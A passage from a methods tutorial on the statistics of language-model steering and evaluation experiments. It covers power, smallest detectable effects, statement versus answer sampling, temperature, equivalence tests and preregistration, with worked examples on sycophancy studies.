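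In a further experiment, Kocielnik and colleagues combined a vector that affects behaviour with one that affects questionnaire answers, to test whether it is harder to push behaviour and answers in opposite directions than in the same direction. Overall, the combined vectors had the intended effect 14 percentage points less often when they pushed in opposite directions. The gap was zero in Qwen, 6 points in OLMo, 10 in Llama and 29 in Ministral, and was highly significant in the last two. When the four models are treated as a sample, the mean gap is 11 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −9 to 31. The result is therefore good evidence about Llama and Ministral but weak evidence about models in general.

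Outside researchers can steer only models whose activations they can access, so even a large set of open-weight models is not a random sample of a population that includes proprietary ones. It is usually best to report the effect for each model by name and to describe how well the models agree without giving a p-value.

A few models can be enough to refute a general claim. Kelkar and colleagues steered Gemma and Qwen with vectors for two further critical roles, a scientist and a contrarian. Gemma became less sycophantic when steered towards either role, but Qwen became less sycophantic when steered away from it. This is enough to reject the claim that steering towards any critical role makes any model less sycophantic.

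## Sample size and the meaning of a null result

Treating the 40 statements in the example data set as a sample gives the average slope a p-value of about 0.09. This p-value can't show whether the vector has no average effect on statements of this kind or 40 statements were too few to detect one. Knowing how small an effect the study could have detected helps in interpreting the result.

### Power and the smallest detectable effect

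A study's power depends on the size of the effect. The smallest detectable effect is the smallest effect that the study has a good chance (by convention, 80%) of detecting.

An estimate is significant at the 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true effect were exactly that large, half of all repetitions of the study would miss it. For 80% of them to succeed, the true effect must be another 0.84 standard errors higher, because 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its mean. The smallest detectable effect is therefore

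$$\delta = (1.96 + 0.84) \times \text{SE} = 2.8 \times \text{SE}.$$

With a standard error of 0.0172, the smallest detectable slope in the example data set is 0.048. If the true slope is 0.03, the study's power is about 42%, so most studies of this size would fail to detect it.

Putting the formula for the standard error of an average slope into this equation and solving for the number of statements gives

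$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\left(\tau^2 + \dfrac{\sigma^2}{m\sum_j x_j^2}\right)}{\delta^2},$$

where $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the true slopes, $\sigma$ the scatter of single answers, $m$ the number of answers per cell and $x_j$ the steering coefficients. Detecting a slope of 0.03 takes about 103 statements with 20 answers per cell. It still takes about 88 with unlimited answers, because $\tau$ doesn't shrink. Detecting half the slope takes four times as many statements.

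The accuracy of these numbers depends on how well the researcher knows the spread of the slopes. If the estimate of that spread comes from a pilot study with 40 statements, the number of statements needed could plausibly be anywhere from 70 to 170 instead of 103.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* has a similar formula for comparing two models and suggests that new evaluations contain at least 1,000 questions. In its worked example, detecting a difference of 3 percentage points takes 969 questions. The calculation uses a variance of 1/9, but its assumptions imply 1/12, which would reduce the number to 727.

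### More statements or more answers

A researcher with a fixed budget has to choose between more statements and more answers to each.

| Statements | Answers per cell | Answers in total | Smallest detectable slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20 | 5,600 | 0.048 |
| 40 | 200 | 56,000 | 0.045 |
| 80 | 10 | 5,600 | 0.036 |
| 160 | 5 | 5,600 | 0.029 |
| 800 | 1 | 5,600 | 0.021 |

Collecting ten times as many answers to the same statements would hardly help, but spreading the original 5,600 answers over 160 statements would make a slope of 0.03 detectable. The error from the scatter of answers depends only on the total number of answers, so spreading them out does not increase it, and each added statement reduces the error from the choice of statements.

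The best number of answers per cell depends on how much it costs to write and check a new statement, relative to the cost of an answer. If statements were free, one answer per cell would be best. With the variances of the example data set, 20 answers per cell is best if a new statement costs as much as about 780 answers, and five is best if it costs as much as 50. The researcher also needs repeated answers to find out which individual statements moved.

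Miller divides the variance of an average score in the same way. For $n$ questions with $K$ answers each,

$$\text{Var}(\bar{s}) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\text{Var}(x) + \frac{\text{E}[\sigma_i^2]}{K}\right).$$

Here $x$ is a question's expected score, so the first term comes from the choice of questions. The second comes from the scatter of answers to the same question, which has variance $\sigma_i^2$ for question $i$. Suppose each answer scores 0 or 1, and the questions' probabilities of scoring 1 are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The first term is then 1/12. An answer with probability $x$ of scoring 1 has variance $x(1-x)$, which averages 1/6. With one answer per question, the bracket is 1/4. Two answers reduce it to 1/6 and four to 1/8, but it can't fall below 1/12, so repeated answers remove at most two thirds of the variance. Reading the token probabilities directly achieves this full reduction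 without repeated sampling.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured how much noise comes from the choice of questions and how much from variation in a model's answers to the same question, using many pairs of models on tests with correct answers. When two models answered the same questions, the variation in answers usually contributed more. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions, two typical models have to differ by about 8 percentage points for the difference to be significant. Averaging many answers per question lowers this threshold to between 2 and 4 points.

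Wang therefore recommends more answers. This is consistent with the table above, because the example data set already has 20 answers per cell. With only one answer per cell, scatter would account for 78% of the variance, so repeated answers would also help a great deal there. A small pilot with several answers per cell shows which part of the variance is larger for a given questionnaire.

### Lowering the temperature

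Miller advises against setting the temperature to 0 to remove the scatter, unless the purpose is to study the model at that temperature. If the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a temperature of 0 turns every probability above 0.5 into 1 and every probability below it into 0. This removes the scatter but triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance is then the same as for a single answer at temperature 1, and averaging repeated answers can no longer reduce it.

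A lower temperature can also change the average. If the probabilities of a correct answer are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, the average score rises from 0.67 to 0.75. Wang's measurements on CRUXEval, another coding test, fit Miller's argument about variance. The total variance was about the same at temperatures of 0.8 and 0.2, but most of it came from scatter among answers to the same question at 0.8 and from differences between questions at 0.2.

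Small shifts on a rating scale can be harder to detect at temperature 0. A rating then changes only when steering pushes the model past the boundary between two ratings, so most statements keep the same rating and a few jump by a whole point. If the rating at temperature 0 is the average rating rounded to the nearest whole number, the standard error of the change between the two extreme coefficients in the example data set would rise from 0.054 points to about 0.078.

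### When new statements are near-copies

The calculations above assume that every new statement is an independent draw from the population. A researcher who runs out of ideas, or asks a language model for 120 more statements, may end up with rewordings of the first 40, which add little information.

Suppose the researcher adds three paraphrases of each of the 40 statements, and the slopes for versions of the same statement have a correlation of 0.8. The 160 statements then carry as much information about the average slope as 47 unrelated ones, and the smallest detectable slope falls only from 0.048 to 0.042. Adding 120 unrelated statements instead would lower it to 0.024. However many paraphrases the researcher adds, the effective number of statements cannot exceed 50.

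The researcher can group statements with similar content, cluster the standard error by group, and stop adding statements when that error stops falling. Analysing paraphrases as separate statements would hide the lack of new material, because the unclustered standard error keeps falling. Broadening the topic to include statements about punctuality, for example, would supply new material but change what the average slope measures.

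### Significant results from weak studies

Low power also makes significant results misleading. With 40 statements, an estimated slope has to be at least about 0.034 to be significant, so if the true slope is 0.03, every significant estimate is too large.

*Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) proposes two quantities to describe this problem. The exaggeration ratio is the average size of the significant estimates divided by the true effect. The Type S error rate (S for "sign") is the share of significant estimates that point in the wrong direction. The table gives normal approximations of both for a study with the same standard error as the example data set.

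| True slope | Power | Average size of significant estimates | Exaggeration ratio | Wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.048 | 80% | 0.054 | 1.1 | almost never |
| 0.030 | 42% | 0.046 | 1.5 | almost never |
| 0.010 | 9% | 0.041 | 4.1 | 6% |
| 0.005 | 6% | 0.041 | 8.1 | 20% |

The significant estimates average between 0.04 and 0.05 whether the true slope is 0.03 or 0.005, so their size is weak evidence of the true slope. Exaggeration becomes a problem when power is below about 50%, and wrong signs become a problem when it is below about 10%.

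The true effect assumed in a power calculation has to come from outside the study. Gelman and Carlin give the example of a survey in which women's voting preferences differed by 17 percentage points between phases of the menstrual cycle, with a standard error of 8.1. Voting preferences barely move during American election campaigns, so they considered 2 points a generous guess for the true difference. If the true difference were 2 points, such a study would have 6% power, and its significant results would exaggerate the effect about tenfold and have the wrong sign 24% of the time. Earlier publications are a risky source for such guesses because their results may also have been selected for significance. The study's own estimate is no use, because power calculated from the observed slope of 0.03 only restates the p-value of 0.09.

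*Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* disputes the value of these quantities for designing or interpreting studies. (Type M is another name for exaggeration.) It recommends testing against a minimum effect instead of zero, and reporting the critical effect size, which is the smallest estimate that would be significant. This approach is better for planning because it doesn't require a guess about the true effect. The 20% in the table is a share of significant results only. With a true slope of 0.005, about 1% of all such studies would produce a significant slope in the wrong direction, so the 20% can sound worse than it is. But readers often see only the one vector out of many that worked, and for them the 20% is the relevant figure.

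### Testing for the absence of a meaningful effect

"No effect found" is a weaker conclusion than "no effect of a size that matters". Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, describe treating the first as the second as one of the most persistent errors in the scientific literature. No test can show that an effect is exactly zero, but an equivalence test can show that it is smaller than a chosen margin. The usual version consists of two one-sided tests:

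1. Choose a margin, the smallest slope that would matter in either direction.
2. Test whether the true slope is below the positive margin, at the 5% level.
3. Test whether it is above the negative margin, also at the 5% level.
4. If both tests are significant, conclude that any effect is smaller than the margin.

This is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the margins. The interval is 90% instead of 95% because each test leaves out 5% on one side.

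In the example data set, the 90% interval runs from 0.001 to 0.059. With a margin of 0.05, the test against −0.05 is clearly significant, but the test against 0.05 has a p-value of about 0.13. The data therefore show neither an effect at the two-sided 5% level nor the absence of a meaningful one. (The interval just excludes zero, which corresponds to a one-sided p-value of 0.044. It would count only if the researcher had planned a one-sided test.)

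The result is different if the claim covers only these 40 statements. The standard error is then 0.007, and the 90% interval runs from 0.019 to 0.041. The vector did raise the average for these statements, but by less than the margin. Tomek and colleagues list this combination as a possible outcome, since a precise study can detect an effect too small to matter.

Equivalence tests need large samples too. If the true slope were zero, a study with 40 statements would have nearly 80% power to show equivalence with a margin of 0.05, but only about 5% power with a margin of 0.03. If the true slope were 0.03, a study would need about 180 statements to have 80% power to show that the slope is below 0.05.

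Even a successful test would show only that the average effect is negligible. If the true slopes vary as much as those in the example data set, about 63% of individual statements have slopes outside ±0.05, so it would be false to say that the vector hardly changes the answers.

### An inconclusive experiment on saved memories

In 2026, a researcher tested whether telling a model to use saved memories only when directly relevant has a different effect when the model has more of them. The questions came from PersistBench, a benchmark that gives a model a profile of memories about a user. The memories invite sycophancy in 200 questions and are needed for a good answer in 100. GPT-5.2 answered with the original profiles and with profiles twice as long, each with and without the instruction.

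| Failure | Original profile: without and with the instruction | Doubled profile: without and with the instruction | Change in the instruction's effect | 97.5% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 58% and 41.5% | 50% and 31.5% | Reduction 2 points larger | −7.5 to 12 |
| Not using relevant memories | 18% and 19% | 21% and 24% | Increase 2 points larger | −10 to 14 |

The ranges are 97.5% instead of 95% to allow for two comparisons. The researcher correctly called the experiment inconclusive. It doesn't show that profile length makes no difference, because the second range includes changes of 10 points or more in either direction. The instruction's side effect with the original profiles was only 1 point.

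The width of the second range implies a standard error of about 5.4 points, so the experiment had at least 80% power only for changes of about 16 points or more. The estimates are this imprecise because each is a difference between two differences and so contains the noise of four failure rates. Detecting a change of 5 points would take about 1,100 questions that require memories, instead of 100.

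### Fixing the margin and the analysis in advance

A researcher who chooses the margin after seeing the results can always make it wide enough to call an effect negligible. If the interval for the vector's effect runs from 0.001 to 0.059, for example, a margin of 0.06 would contain it. In *Equivalence Tests*, Lakens (2017) therefore bases the margin on the smallest effect of interest and recommends fixing it beforehand.

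One way to find the smallest effect of interest is to ask the people concerned. *Making 'null effects' informative* cites research on back pain, in which patients said they felt "slightly better" rather than the same once their pain had changed by 9 mm on a 100 mm scale. A developer could similarly show users pairs of answers and measure how much steering it takes for them to notice a difference.

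The margin can also be based on the explanation being tested. Tomek and colleagues imagine a drug that halves the force of a muscle. If explaining this would require acidification of about 0.3 pH units, a margin of 0.1 is strict enough to rule out acidification as a sufficient explanation. Likewise, if a particular direction in the activations is proposed to explain why a persona raises ratings by 0.6 points, steering along that direction should produce a similar shift. A margin of 0.2 points would be reasonable.

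A margin of 0.05 on the slope amounts to 0.15 points across the whole grid, or roughly one answer in seven moving up by one step. Whether a shift of that size matters depends on how the model is used, and readers can disagree with the chosen margin if the researcher states it.

Preregistration means publishing the plan before collecting the data. Lin considers it essential for research on language models because new data are so easy to collect that researchers can try many analyses. The plan should specify the model version, temperature and prompt variants, the analysis, and how far the conclusions are meant to generalize. It should also name one or a few main tests, with a correction such as Holm's if there are several, and label everything else as exploratory. Prompts usually need some trial and error, so Lin suggests registering the development of the questionnaire first and then the final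 experiment.

The plan also needs a rule for when to stop collecting data. If a researcher adds statements in batches of 40 and tests after each batch, up to five times, the chance of a false positive is about 14% instead of 5%. Stopping when the confidence interval is narrow enough avoids this, because the width doesn't depend on whether the effect looks significant. Lin gives the example of repeating a questionnaire until the 95% interval for the mean is within ±0.2 on a five-point scale. That interval would be much too wide to detect a shift of 0.09 points, and repeated runs reduce only the uncertainty that comes from the answers. For a claim about statements of this kind, the researcher could instead add statements until the interval for the average slope is within ±0.02, which would take about 115 statements.

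### A persona study with a published power analysis

Metheney and Yehle (2025) published a preregistration and a power analysis for *Generative AI as a Safety Net for Survey Question Refinement*. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to find problems in 262 survey questions, either with no persona or in the role of a survey design expert or a linguist. They recorded which of 11 kinds of problem each reply mentioned.

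For the power analysis, they simulated studies with 200 to 350 questions and persona effects of 0.1, 0.41 and 0.7 logits, which they called small, medium and large. They had no earlier studies to base these effect sizes on. They ran the simulations with and without a Bonferroni correction for 11 tests, although they planned to use the less strict Holm procedure. The sample size was the number of questions, not the number of replies (1,571).

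The most precisely measured persona effect in their results has a standard error of 0.14 logits. This gives a power of about 83% for a medium effect without correction and 54% with a Bonferroni correction, but only 11% for a small effect even without correction. The other persona effects have larger standard errors, so the power to detect an effect of the same size is lower. All these figures are probably optimistic, because the model has no random slopes for questions.

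Planning didn't prevent every problem. Vague terms appeared in 98% of the replies, so the persona had almost no room to increase that rate. A pilot could have revealed this. Metheney and Yehle also registered their plan on 23 November 2023, but data collection ran from September to December, so they may have collected some of the data before registering.

Most of the persona effects were not significant, but only some of these null results rule out a meaningful effect. The linguist persona changed how often the models pointed out unfair presumptions by −0.05 logits, with a 90% interval from −0.28 to 0.18. If effects smaller than 0.41 logits, a medium effect, are too small to matter, this interval rules out a meaningful change in either direction. The survey expert persona changed how often the models flagged sensitive questions by −0.31 logits, with an interval from −0.67 to 0.05, so a meaningful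 decrease remains possible.
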